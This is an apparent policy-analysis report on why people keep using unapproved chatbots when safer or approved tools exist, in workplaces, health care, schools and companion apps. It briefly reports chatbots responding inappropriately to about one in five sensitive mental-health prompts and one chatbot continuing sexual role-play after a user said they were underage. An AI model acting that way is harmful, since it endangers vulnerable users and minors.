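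Adopting an in-house assistant for security reasons doesn't guarantee a safer result either. Tangermann mentions reports that AI tools had caused outages at Amazon, which the company disputed. Keeping code inside the company's systems protects it from leaking but doesn't stop an agent from writing bad code.

### Approving the tool people prefer

When Amazon put Claude Code on Bedrock, it gave engineers the program they wanted and kept control of the environment it ran in. An engineer who breaks the rule by using her own subscription now saves little or no time. In the decision rule from the previous section, *V* falls almost to zero, so the employer doesn't need harsher penalties or more surveillance. She may still prefer her own account for privacy from her employer (*M*).

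This remedy works when the danger comes from the account, the contract or where the data goes. It doesn't stop a model from giving bad advice or an agent from deleting the wrong files, because the approved version will make the same mistakes.

The approved version may also arrive late and have fewer features. ChatGPT received nearly 65% of the public's visits to chatbot sites in January 2026, about three times Gemini's share (*Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). The Pentagon announced on 9 February that it was adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, but staff could not use it until 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The military version started with chat, files, projects and custom assistants, with other features to follow. The Pentagon said it offered "a familiar commercial experience", which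 should help people who already use ChatGPT at home.

Sometimes the employer and the supplier can't agree on terms. The Pentagon had planned to offer Claude as well. Anthropic wanted the contract to limit its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon demanded access for any lawful purpose. The department then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. A federal judge ruled against the department in August 2026, but the department did not include Claude among the models it added to GenAI.mil at the end of that month.

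An employer can also stop paying for a tool its employees already use. Microsoft encouraged employees to get used to Claude Code, then withdrew it about six months later. Those employees now know how useful it is, and any of them could buy a subscription. There is no public evidence that they have used personal accounts for Microsoft's code, but the company may have created a demand for such accounts.

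Approving a popular tool may not meet people's needs for long, because their preferences change quickly. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that Claude Code had caught the company off guard. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*, reports Nadella's view that the traditional code editor had faded within six months of Claude Code's arrival. An organisation that reviews its list of approved tools once a year could miss such a change.

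### Measuring the effect on personal accounts

None of these organisations appears to have published data on whether people used personal accounts less after an approved tool arrived, or more after it disappeared. *Understanding the evaluation's role in measuring the impact of AI interventions* (Morrall, 2025) describes a plan by the Department for Business and Trade to survey staff before and after they got access to Redbox. If both surveys also asked about outside chatbots, and staff still waiting for access answered the same questions, the results would be enough to calculate a rough displacement ratio.

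Some of the decisions also created natural experiments. When the Army blocked NIPRGPT in April 2025, Air Force personnel could still use it. If visits to public chatbots then rose on the Army's network but not on the Air Force's, that would suggest NIPRGPT had been replacing some of those visits. The effect might be small, because soldiers could use CamoGPT instead.

Microsoft may have a cleaner comparison. It could count connections to personal Claude accounts before and after June 2026, both from the division that lost Claude Code and from any divisions that kept their licences. Coding agents usually run on work computers, so the company's network logs should record more of this use than they would for a chatbot on an employee's phone. The closure of NIPRGPT would be much harder to study, because all its users lost it at once, three weeks after its replacement arrived.

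## Unapproved chatbots in health care

In health care, an AI tool may need a regulator's approval as well as an employer's. The regulator's review can take much longer than an office security review, and in the meantime doctors and patients can open ChatGPT on their phones.

### What Swedish doctors used ChatGPT for

Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed written answers from 357 doctors. The survey questions covered how AI had changed the doctors' work and what hindered its use, without mentioning unapproved tools. While sorting the answers, the researchers noticed that the doctors were mostly describing general chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, on personal accounts and their own devices, so they restarted the analysis to focus on this use.

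Some doctors consulted ChatGPT about diagnoses as they would a colleague. One entered a patient's medical history and test results, with identifying details removed, and got back a list of possible conditions. Another asked in English about puzzling symptoms because ChatGPT handled Swedish less well. Doctors also used it to keep up with research and to do paperwork, such as turning complex radiology reports into letters that patients could follow. Others used it out of curiosity, and a few had programmed their own tools.

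Only doctors who already used AI could take part, so the study can't show how common any of this is. The doctors answered in December 2023 and January 2024, when probably few of them had an approved chatbot to reject. Petersson and colleagues conclude that the doctors were mainly making up for the lack of approved tools. That is plausible, but we can't tell from it whether they would have stopped using ChatGPT if their hospitals had offered an approved one.

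An office worker who uses ChatGPT without permission usually breaks only her employer's rules, but for a doctor in the European Union, the law matters too. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software intended for diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment counts as a medical device and must pass a conformity assessment before clinical use. ChatGPT has not passed one, so Petersson and colleagues consider it unauthorised for diagnosis even if a hospital permits it. Removing the patient's name protects privacy but doesn't change this. The rules for administrative work and research are less clear and depend mostly on the hospital.

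### British general practitioners

Researchers have surveyed about 1,000 British general practitioners (GPs) each year since 2024 through Doctors.net.uk, a professional network. *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* (Kharko, Locher and colleagues, 2025) describes the first survey, *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) the second, and *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) the third.

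| | February 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs surveyed | 1,006 | 1,005 | 1,004 |
| Used generative AI in clinical practice | 20% | 25% | 52% |
| Used ChatGPT | – | 18% | 35% |
| Used Heidi Health | – | 4% | 24% |

Heidi Health makes an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. As the scribe spread, the share of GPs using ChatGPT doubled instead of falling. At least 71 of the 522 AI users in 2026 had used both tools.

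The surveys are weak evidence that displacement failed, because they could hardly have detected it if it had happened. The 2025 questionnaire asked which tools GPs had ever used, and the 2026 survey kept its core questions. A GP who gave up ChatGPT for Heidi would still count as a user of both. Some of Heidi's rise may also be due to the questionnaire, because in 2025 GPs had to write its name in under "other". All three surveys drew on volunteers from one website, who may be keener on technology than most GPs.

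These surveys also don't separate approved tools from unapproved ones. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, which surveyed 2,108 GPs, comes closer. Thirteen per cent used only AI tools that their practice provided, 11% used only tools they had found themselves, and 4% used both. So about a quarter of the GPs who used their practice's AI also used tools they had found themselves. That is close to the 15% and 21% in Netskope's office traffic data, and far below Gartner's 88%.

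In January 2025, only 3% of GPs said their employer had prohibited generative AI, but 85% said their employer hadn't encouraged it and 95% had received no training from them. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* describes the choice of tools as a "wild west". GPs who reported a ban were more likely than others to use AI, but there were only 35 of them.

AI scribes are the best example of a purpose-built medical tool that doctors have taken up. *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care* (Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of 598 GPs used one and another 23% had used one in the past, so more than a third of those who had tried a scribe had stopped. The 40% may be too high for GPs in general, since only 21% of those in the January 2026 survey used AI to write notes during consultations.

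An AI scribe saves the doctor from typing up a consultation, whereas ChatGPT can write the notes only if she first describes the consultation to it. The NHS, Britain's public health service, has national guidance on scribes, while other uses of AI depend on local policy. But even a scribe that works perfectly doesn't help a doctor who wants a second opinion. Of the GPs who used AI in 2026, 28% used it to suggest diagnoses. The share was 47% among locums, who fill in temporarily at different practices, and 21% among practice partners. Locums may have less access to a practice's own tools, or they may just see more unfamiliar patients.

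### How certification creates a gap

To get a medical product certified, its maker states what it is for and collects evidence that it works for that purpose. This usually requires the product to have a "locked" scope (Chua, McMahon and Kos, *Shadow AI in Consumer Health*, 2026). General chatbots have no single purpose, and their makers replace the underlying models every few months. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) points out that a test of one version may not describe the system people are using a few weeks later. It recommends tying each certificate to a specific version and date. A company might then have to repeat some of the tests to put a better model in its certified product.

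Even a fast approval process can leave a product well behind the newest models. Germany's scheme for digital health apps allows three months for an initial review, followed by a 12-month trial for products that pass. If a company kept the same model throughout, the model would be 15 months old by the end. At the recent rate of progress on Epoch AI's index, it would trail the newest models by about 17.5 points, nearly the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

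This doesn't mean the app would be worse for patients. The index doesn't measure medical safety, and a program that guides people through breathing exercises doesn't need the best model.

Certification also puts most of the burden on companies that declare a medical purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts software intended for administration or general wellness from its medical device rules. AI companies state in their terms of service that their general chatbots do not give medical advice, which helps keep the chatbots outside those rules regardless of how many people ask them about symptoms. OpenAI's terms also limit its liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater.

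State laws have a similar gap. Illinois and Nevada prohibit AI systems from delivering therapy, and Rhode Island and Maine followed in 2026. But according to Golden and Aboujaoude, many of the new state laws on mental health chatbots don't cover general chatbots that people use for support but that aren't marketed for it. A small company that openly offers AI therapy can therefore face stricter rules than OpenAI, which has far more users in distress.

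Regulators can certify an AI tool if its purpose is narrow enough. By November 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, none of them for mental health. A few weeks later it cleared a tool for managing insulin, the first authorised device in which patients interact with a language model.

### Faster approval or slower review?

In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, Rader and Brownstein (2026) argue that health systems need to approve tools faster and also earn the trust of doctors and patients. They believe slow approval leads doctors to work around the rules, even when the process is open and well meant, and that fast approval without trust risks a public backlash. They favour regulatory sandboxes, in which tools are tested under a regulator's supervision, while involving patients and explaining decisions publicly. Every EU country must have an AI sandbox by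 August 2027.

Their example of a backlash is a data platform that the American company Palantir runs for the NHS in England. The NHS says the platform has helped it treat about 110,000 more patients in operating theatres and cut discharge delays by 15%. But about 60,000 patients withdrew their records over four months in mid-2026, and a parliamentary committee advised the government to prepare to drop the platform. This shows that a useful system can lose public support, but it is weak evidence that launching too quickly caused the backlash, because a minister linked the withdrawals to press coverage of Palantir's role, and a slower launch would not have changed the supplier.

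There are good reasons to review medical chatbots slowly. At an FDA meeting in November 2025, a speaker listed hazards such as missing a crisis or misinterpreting symptoms (FDA summary). Golden and Aboujaoude cite work by Moore and colleagues in which widely used models responded inappropriately to about one in five sensitive mental health prompts. Therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and newer, larger models were not consistently better. The worst failures are rare, so a short pilot could easily miss them. Approval may also lead doctors to check a tool's answers less carefully.

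However, people don't stop using general chatbots while the regulator reviews a safer one. Suppose 1,000 patients a month ask a general chatbot about their symptoms, and 20 of them get dangerous advice. If they all switched to a new medical chatbot, 10 would get dangerous advice, or five if the regulator spent another year improving it first. Releasing it now would prevent 120 cases over that year. The extra review would then prevent five more cases a month, so it would take two years to make up for the delay, by which time the product might be obsolete. If only a tenth of the patients switched, both benefits would be a tenth as large, so it would still take two years.

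The early release looks much worse if it attracts people who would otherwise have used no chatbot. With 1,000 such users a month, it would cause another 120 cases of dangerous advice in the first year and cancel out the whole gain. These numbers are invented, but they show why a regulator should want to know whether a new product will replace a riskier one or add to the number of people using AI.

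### How many patients use general chatbots?

OpenAI says that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, according to Chua and colleagues. Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support vary with the group surveyed, as in two surveys cited by Golden and Aboujaoude. In a nationally representative survey in late 2025, 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults had used a chatbot for mental health advice, and most of those users had told nobody. In a nonrepresentative online survey of 499 American adults with mental health conditions, the figure was 48.7%.

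OpenAI estimates that each week about 1.2 million people, or 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) surveyed first-time visitors to a psychotherapy clinic at a German university hospital between October 2025 and March 2026. Of the 812 who answered, 30% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The proportion was similar among people who had never had therapy (27%), had had it in the past (30%) or were currently in treatment (32%).

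The figures don't show that people with a therapist were less likely to have used a chatbot. However, the question covered any past use, so some patients may have stopped when their therapy began. Others used chatbots between sessions or when they had nobody else to talk to. Weekly appointments can't replace chatbots for these uses because chatbots are available at any hour.

### National health assistants

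Chua and colleagues call it shadow AI when patients use chatbots outside the health system's oversight. They propose that governments offer or certify health assistants that can do things ordinary chatbots can't. In 2025, the NHS in England and the US agency that runs Medicare announced plans for AI assistants. The NHS version would let patients book appointments, refer themselves for some services and get instant advice on non-urgent problems.

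Under the proposal, only approved assistants would have access to patient records, specialist referrals and public funding. Developers would begin with low-risk administrative tasks and earn permission for riskier ones as they collected evidence. They would also have to pass urgent questions to human clinicians and share liability for mistakes.

Chua and colleagues list six common reasons for using general chatbots. Their remedy deals with some much better than others:

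| Why people use general chatbots | What an approved national assistant would offer |
|---|---|
| Gaps in access to care | Referral to a clinician, if one is available |
| Personalised answers | Answers that draw on medical records |
| Convenience | Advice and booking in one place, but only for health |
| Effectiveness | Little at first, because it would begin with administrative tasks |
| Perceived empathy | No particular advantage |
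| Privacy | Possibly less, because it would connect to medical records |

Privacy may be the hardest of these to fix. Someone who hasn't told anyone she talks to a chatbot about her depression may not want the conversation stored with her medical records. OpenAI might keep it too, but her doctor won't see it. Employees who avoid a monitored work account have a similar motive. The withdrawals from the NHS data platform suggest that some patients care a great deal about who handles their records.

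The national assistant's access to referrals is an advantage, but its value depends on the rest of the health service. If the assistant can only put people on a six-month waiting list, they will still need somebody to talk to in the meantime. Many people might book appointments through the assistant and keep asking ChatGPT about their worries, much as office staff use Copilot to find emails and ChatGPT to write.

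The proposal is more promising as a way to bring popular chatbots under supervision. Private products could qualify too, including ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Patients could then keep a tool they like, as Amazon's engineers did when the company approved Claude Code. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not want to slow down for this, and that unapproved use will probably persist because it is convenient. Two of them have a professional interest in the subject, since McMahon runs Healthdirect Australia, a national health advice service, and Kos is chief medical officer of Heidi Health.

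### Why Woebot and Yara closed

Woebot, one of the first therapy chatbots, launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017. It led people through short, mostly scripted conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. In 2021 the FDA gave a related product for postpartum depression its "breakthrough" designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). The company closed the app on 30 June 2025.

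The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the shutdown on the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements for marketing authorisation. Aguilar (2025), in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*, reports that the requirements were a problem even before the company tried to add generative AI. The FDA had also given no guidance on how to test products built on language models. The company had run its own trial of a generative version (Campellone, Eaneff and colleagues), but Darcy decided to close the app and work on something outside the FDA's jurisdiction.

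Her account fits the problem with certification well. Woebot's scripts made it predictable but less flexible than ChatGPT, and replacing them with a language model would have made approval more uncertain. Still, regulation may not fully explain the closure. The app had operated for eight years without marketing authorisation, so regulation was presumably an obstacle only to selling it as a medical treatment. Golden and Aboujaoude think the closure also reflects a wider preference for generative systems. A founder may find it easier to blame a regulator than a lack of demand, and neither account includes figures on how many users Woebot lost to general chatbots.

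Yara AI, another therapy chatbot, closed later in 2025 because its co-founder, Joe Braidwood, had come to believe that AI was unsafe for people in crisis. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes a post in which he called it "Not just inadequate. Dangerous." The company had also run out of money in July, and Fortune (2025) reports that Braidwood was reluctant to pitch to an interested investor while he had these concerns. Yara had only "low thousands" of users, and many of the people it hoped to attract were using ChatGPT.

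Braidwood may have been right about the danger, but closing Yara did not keep vulnerable people away from AI. Some of its users probably went to a general chatbot, which might handle a crisis better or worse than Yara would have. If the most cautious developers leave the market, people who want to talk to an AI will have to choose among products from less cautious developers.

### Tools that work and tools that people choose

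There is some evidence that purpose-built chatbots help their users. *App-based conversational agents for tinnitus distress and mental health* cites studies in which Woebot reduced symptoms of anxiety and depression. Golden and Aboujaoude describe a randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. After four and eight weeks, Therabot users had improved more than people on a waiting list. The Therabot users sent an average of 260 messages over 24 days, so they did not find it too dull to use.

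Clinicians reviewed every message that Therabot generated, so the trial doesn't show how safe it would be without that review. The comparison with a waiting list also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of getting some attention. The researchers gave participants Therabot, so nobody had to find it among hundreds of apps or choose it over ChatGPT.

Outside trials, few people seem to make that choice. In the German clinic, 62% of the patients who had used a chatbot for mental health named ChatGPT and 11% named Gemini, while nearly a quarter didn't say which. Diel and colleagues call the use of purpose-built tools "extremely sparse", citing Honestly AI, which one patient named, as an example. A therapeutic label probably doesn't put people off, since Character.AI, a site where people talk to AI characters, has reportedly hosted nearly 20 million chats with a character called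 "Licensed CBT Therapist". People already used that site, whereas a patient has to hear about a specialist app and decide to install it.

A prescription could solve the problem of finding the app, but it would add a delay. The FDA's digital health committee spent its November 2025 meeting on a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression, according to Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025). A patient would have to see a doctor before using such a product, but many of those who most need an alternative to ChatGPT use it because they can't get an appointment.

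People don't necessarily stop using a general chatbot when it fails to help them, either. Of the German patients who had used one in a personal crisis, 68% said it hadn't helped. Yet about half of those who used a chatbot at least weekly had found one unhelpful in a crisis. For some, the crisis may have been recent, and they may stop later. But many also used chatbots to understand a diagnosis or organise their day, and a chatbot that gives a bad answer in a crisis can still be useful for those tasks.

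Some patients want things that a safe tool ought to refuse. Four described using chatbots to count calories or lose weight in ways that Diel and colleagues thought reflected symptoms of an eating disorder. A good mental health chatbot would decline to help and try to steer them toward treatment, which would make it safer for them but also give them a reason to go back to ChatGPT.

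## Safer chatbots for children and students

Safer chatbots for children and students often protect their users by withholding something most of them want. A girl with maths homework due tomorrow may want the answers, but a good tutor would make her work them out. A lonely teenager may want a companion that will talk all night, but a safer one would stop at bedtime.

A better model may give the girl clearer hints, but it still won't give her the answers she wants, so the conflict remains. Amazon could satisfy its engineers by running the coding agent they wanted on its own cloud service, but a school can't resolve the conflict by offering a chatbot that gives answers, because copying an answer from a school account teaches her no more than copying it from a personal one.

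Some evidence suggests that withholding answers helps. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues gave high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4. The students solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version that gave only tutor-style guidance avoided this harm.

### Khan Academy's tutor in Tennessee

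Khan Academy, which provides online lessons and exercises, launched an AI tutor, Khanmigo, in 2023. It gives pupils hints and questions instead of answers. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in a randomised trial at 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026.

Pupils who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and practice software, without an AI tutor.

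Pupils in the chosen grades gained an extra 1.3 national percentile ranks per term, which is about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. For those who took part throughout the second year, the estimated gain was 0.14 standard deviations. Results from the state's own maths test were not yet available.

Khanmigo may have contributed little to the gain. Students gained about 0.007 standard deviations per hour of practice, which is within the range of 0.005 to 0.009 that earlier research found for Khan Academy without the tutor. The trial can't show how much Khanmigo contributed because no group used Khan Academy with Khanmigo switched off.

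Records from 563 pupils in the second year show that most of them rarely used the tutor. Ninety-six per cent messaged it at least once, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most of the messages contained little mathematics:

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Short answers to Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Clicks on suggested prompts | 24.2% |
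| Mathematical questions or steps of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low-effort messages, such as "idk" or requests for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-topic messages | 9.3% |

Oreopoulos and Low think the main problem was that struggling pupils seldom ask for help at all. It is unclear whether pupils also ignored Khanmigo because it wouldn't give them answers. Some certainly tried to get them, but requests for the answer were only part of the 12.6%, and pupils may have stopped asking once they learned that it didn't work. Pupils' short replies are also ambiguous, since Khanmigo's questions invite short replies. A chatbot that gave answers might have been more popular, but the trial didn't include one.

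In January 2026 Khan Academy made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically soon after the page loaded, but pupils messaged it no more often than before. LA School Report describes a Stanford study of another AI tutor, which pupils used for about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, though they were supposed to complete two 30-minute sessions.

Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises the 0.14 figure in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*. The figure is a fair defence of the whole programme, which costs about $15 per pupil per year, but a weaker defence of the tutor.

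Oreopoulos and Low don't report what pupils used outside the sessions. A pupil might have ignored Khanmigo in class and used ChatGPT for her homework, or used neither. So the trial shows that a school can provide a safer tutor without getting pupils to use it much, but it doesn't show that the pupils preferred something riskier.

### Course assistants at universities

Some university students have been keener on course assistants, chatbots that answer questions using the lecturer's materials. *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025) reports on an online hub that included one. Of the 48 students who used the hub, 46 used its chatbot, and they sent 555 messages, or about 12 each. Use rose sharply around deadlines and exams. These figures leave out students who never opened the hub, so they may exaggerate the chatbot's popularity with the class.

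In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors noticed heavy AI use before exams. About a quarter described changes in human support. One said far fewer students were emailing about course logistics or coming to office hours. Another worried about the loss of contact, saying "in some way, they all turn to AI".

This suggests that a course assistant may replace help from the lecturer. That saves the lecturer time and may suit students who need help late at night, but it doesn't reduce their use of ChatGPT.

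*Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) analyses log data from 77,543 enrolled students, but a university's logs of its own assistant don't record what students do in ChatGPT.

One experiment, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), did measure use of more than one tool. Researchers gave some students ChatGPT accounts and allowed them to use AI. The share using ChatGPT was 60.2 percentage points higher among these students than among the others, while the share using other AI models was only 2.9 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. So access to one popular chatbot didn't lead many students to try others. The experiment doesn't show whether a restricted assistant would have kept students away from ChatGPT, because ChatGPT was the tool they received.

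The conversations show that 56% of the students with accounts asked ChatGPT to explain concepts and 29% had it draft responses. A restricted course assistant could explain concepts just as well, perhaps better if it knew the syllabus, but it would have to refuse much of the drafting. Students who wanted drafts would still have a reason to use ChatGPT.

### New York and Los Angeles

In September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States decided that many pupils shouldn't use even approved AI tools at school. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils up to the eighth grade. It affects nearly 600,000 children, two-thirds of the city's pupils, according to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026). High school students can still use a few approved tools. Tech Policy Press reports that the district proposed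 in March to leave most decisions to individual teachers, but withdrew the plan after a backlash.

Los Angeles announced its own moratorium later the same day. It covers about 378,000 pupils of all ages, but only on the district's laptops and tablets. The district had previously allowed pupils aged 13 and over to use AI tools, according to LAist.

Even on school devices, a ban may be hard to enforce. Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that companies are building AI into many of the digital tools that pupils already use.

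The rules also can't stop a pupil from using ChatGPT on her own phone. If she used a supervised tool at school and ChatGPT at home, the Los Angeles rule takes away only the supervised one. She may then do more of her work without AI, which is what many of the parents who campaigned for the ban wanted, or she may do the same work with ChatGPT in the evening.

It is too early to know whether the bans have driven more pupils to ChatGPT or away from AI. The September reports describe the rules and couldn't show how pupils would respond, so any claim about either effect is an assumption.

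Los Angeles could use an anonymous survey to find out whether approved AI tools had been replacing some use of personal chatbots. Pupils just over 13 lost access to approved tools under the ban, while those just under 13 already had no access to them. If use of personal chatbots grew much faster in the older group after the ban, the approved tools had probably been replacing some of it.

### Character.AI without open-ended chat

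People use companion chatbots mainly for the conversation, so limiting it removes their main attraction. In October 2025, after several lawsuits alleging that it had endangered children, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. According to Fortune (2025), the company first limited these chats to two hours a day, then lowered the limit, with a complete ban due by 25 November.

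Character.ai said teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with its characters. It also launched Stories, a visual adventure game in which the player chooses what happens next, according to TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged*. Stories might satisfy teenagers who used the site for entertainment, but it is a poor substitute for those who wanted a character that would remember a bad day at school and ask about it.

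Some teenagers had used the chats to cope with difficult feelings. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, found that some users felt they had lost that support when the restrictions came in. They wanted time to adjust and something else to turn to. Others accepted the need for limits but objected to rules written as if people used companions only for sexual content.

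*Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat* quotes a self-described teenager who was angry about the ban on open-ended chat but also happy because "my addiction might be over finally". People can want a companion and also want to stop using it, so a drop in use after a restriction doesn't necessarily mean that the product has failed them.

### Where did the teenagers go?

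The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found Reddit threads full of teenagers pleading for other AI companions, and small developers trying to recruit them. On one small site, Seewa.AI, about a third of the photos users had uploaded were tagged "intimate". The Bureau also reports that Britain's main online safety law is lagging behind such sites.

This is credible evidence that some teenagers wanted to move and that riskier sites welcomed them. Nobody appears to have published how many moved. People who post on Reddit about losing a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, and someone who quietly stopped using it would have had little reason to post.

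Children were already using alternatives before the ban. In a 2025 study of Australian children's app use, reported in Scoop's *Australian Children Spent More Than Two Hours A Day On TikTok*, 1.9% used PolyBuzz, which advertised "free, private, unrestricted AI chat", and 1.3% used Character.AI. Most of the data predate the ban, so the ban can't explain PolyBuzz's lead. The same measurements for 2026 would be much more informative about the ban's effect.

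Character.AI's own user numbers aren't enough to answer the question. The company had more than 28 million monthly users around the time of the announcement, according to Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*. A court filing of October 2026 gives about 12 million, but it is unclear from the filing whether that figure dates from before or after the ban, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*. Adults may also have left for other reasons, such as the advertisements the company introduced in 2025.

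The filing was part of the company's bankruptcy, but that bankruptcy isn't good evidence that a companion service can't survive without teenagers. Monthly advertising revenue grew despite the ban, from $0.5 million in July 2025 to $2.5 million in August 2026. The company was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely because running the AI was expensive, and lawsuits and regulators had scared off investors.

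### Working out who is a child

A teenager could also get round the ban without leaving Character.AI. Hwb, a Welsh government education site, says that users entered their own date of birth and could easily give a false one. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 gets the adult version, with none of the protections for teenagers. The company also counts her as an adult, so a fall in the number of under-18s chatting could partly reflect more teenagers lying about their age. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*, reports 2.1 million American accounts whose owners had declared that they were under 18, a figure that leaves out minors who hadn't.

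Stricter checks can also drive people away. One user in the study of overreliance quit a platform that asked for a face scan, fearing hackers or exposure. Some protections fail even when children are truthful about their age. Another user told a chatbot during a role-play that they were underage, and it carried on with the sexual content.

OpenAI has introduced age prediction in ChatGPT, which estimates whether a user is a minor and applies extra safeguards if so. This avoids relying on a date of birth, but any such system will make mistakes. If 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors, a system that identifies 90% of them and misclassifies 5% of the adults would restrict 90 minors and 45 adults, and miss ten minors. A third of the people it restricted would be adults, who would then have to prove their age or accept the teenage version.

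OpenAI also lets parents link their accounts to their children's. Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a test in which two of four linked parents received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but parents who receive no warning can't assume that nothing is wrong.

### When a safer product is worthwhile anyway

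A safer product can reduce harm even if some users leave for a worse one. Let *r* be the share of users who leave, *k* the harm each of them suffers on the new service relative to the old one, and *s* the harm that remains, on the same scale, for everyone else. The change reduces total harm if

*r* × *k* + (1 − *r*) × *s* < 1.

Suppose some users leave for a service three times as harmful as the original, and the safety change removes 90% of the harm for those who stay. If 20% of users leave, total harm falls by 32%. If 40% leave, it rises by 26%. The break-even point is about 31%, so a company could lose more than a quarter of its young users to a much more harmful competitor and still reduce total harm.

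This assumes that the users who leave are at no greater risk than the others, which is probably too optimistic. The most attached users have the strongest reason to look for a replacement, and may also be the most vulnerable. If a tenth of the users suffered half of the original harm, and all of them moved to the more harmful service, total harm would rise by 55% even though 90% of users had stayed or given up companions. A company therefore needs to know which users left as well as how many.

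The calculation also covers only existing users. A child who first tries Character.AI after the ban has no favourite character to lose, and may never look for a less restricted site. If enough newcomers start with the safer version, it could reduce harm in the long run despite making things worse at first.

In education, a safer product may be worthwhile even if it doesn't replace the tools pupils already use. The Tennessee pupils learned more maths with Khan Academy, whatever they did with ChatGPT at home. A school can reasonably buy a tutor for that reason, as long as it doesn't assume that pupils have stopped copying answers from elsewhere.

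## What blocking the preferred tool achieves

If an organisation can't make its approved tool as attractive as the one people prefer, it can try to take the preferred one away. An employer can forbid the tool in writing or block it on work devices, and a government can block it nationwide.

A written ban can cover all of an employee's work, even on her own phone, but it affects only people who know about it and choose to obey. Blocking the tool on work devices also stops people who have never read the policy, though they can still use it on their personal phones. A national block covers personal phones and home computers, but also cuts off everyone whose use was harmless.

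### Written bans

Many people break written rules about AI. Canale and Soulis cite the global survey by Gillespie and colleagues, in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies.

Some people have more to lose from a ban than others. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and partially sighted software professionals, some of whom feared falling behind at work without AI. Of the eight whose employers banned generative AI, five said they used it secretly. Eight people are too few to estimate how common this is, and some of the other three may have used it without admitting it. A block on work devices wouldn't have stopped the three interviewees who described using their personal laptops.

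### What blocks on work devices stop

In Netskope's data, 90% of organisations were actively blocking at least one AI app, and the average organisation was blocking ten. A block counts as active only if it stops people who try to use the app. Netskope considers these policies very effective. Over the year to October 2025, the number of AI apps it tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600, but the average number used in an organisation rose only from six to eight.

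That comparison makes blocking look more powerful than it is. An office wouldn't use five times as many AI apps just because five times as many existed. If the average organisation used eight apps and blocked ten others, its staff had tried about 18. Blocking kept them from using ten of those, but it doesn't explain why they weren't using the other 1,580 or so, which apparently nobody there had tried to use.

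Organisations also tend to block apps other than the ones people want most. The most frequently blocked were ZeroGPT, which tries to detect AI-written text (45% of organisations), and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek (43%). Meanwhile, 77% of organisations were using ChatGPT. An employee who can't open DeepSeek can often use ChatGPT instead, so she has little reason to look for a way round the block.

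Employers can also use software that inspects what staff send and blocks particular uploads instead of a whole app. Only 28% of organisations had real-time controls of any kind on personal ChatGPT accounts, compared with 43% for Google Drive.

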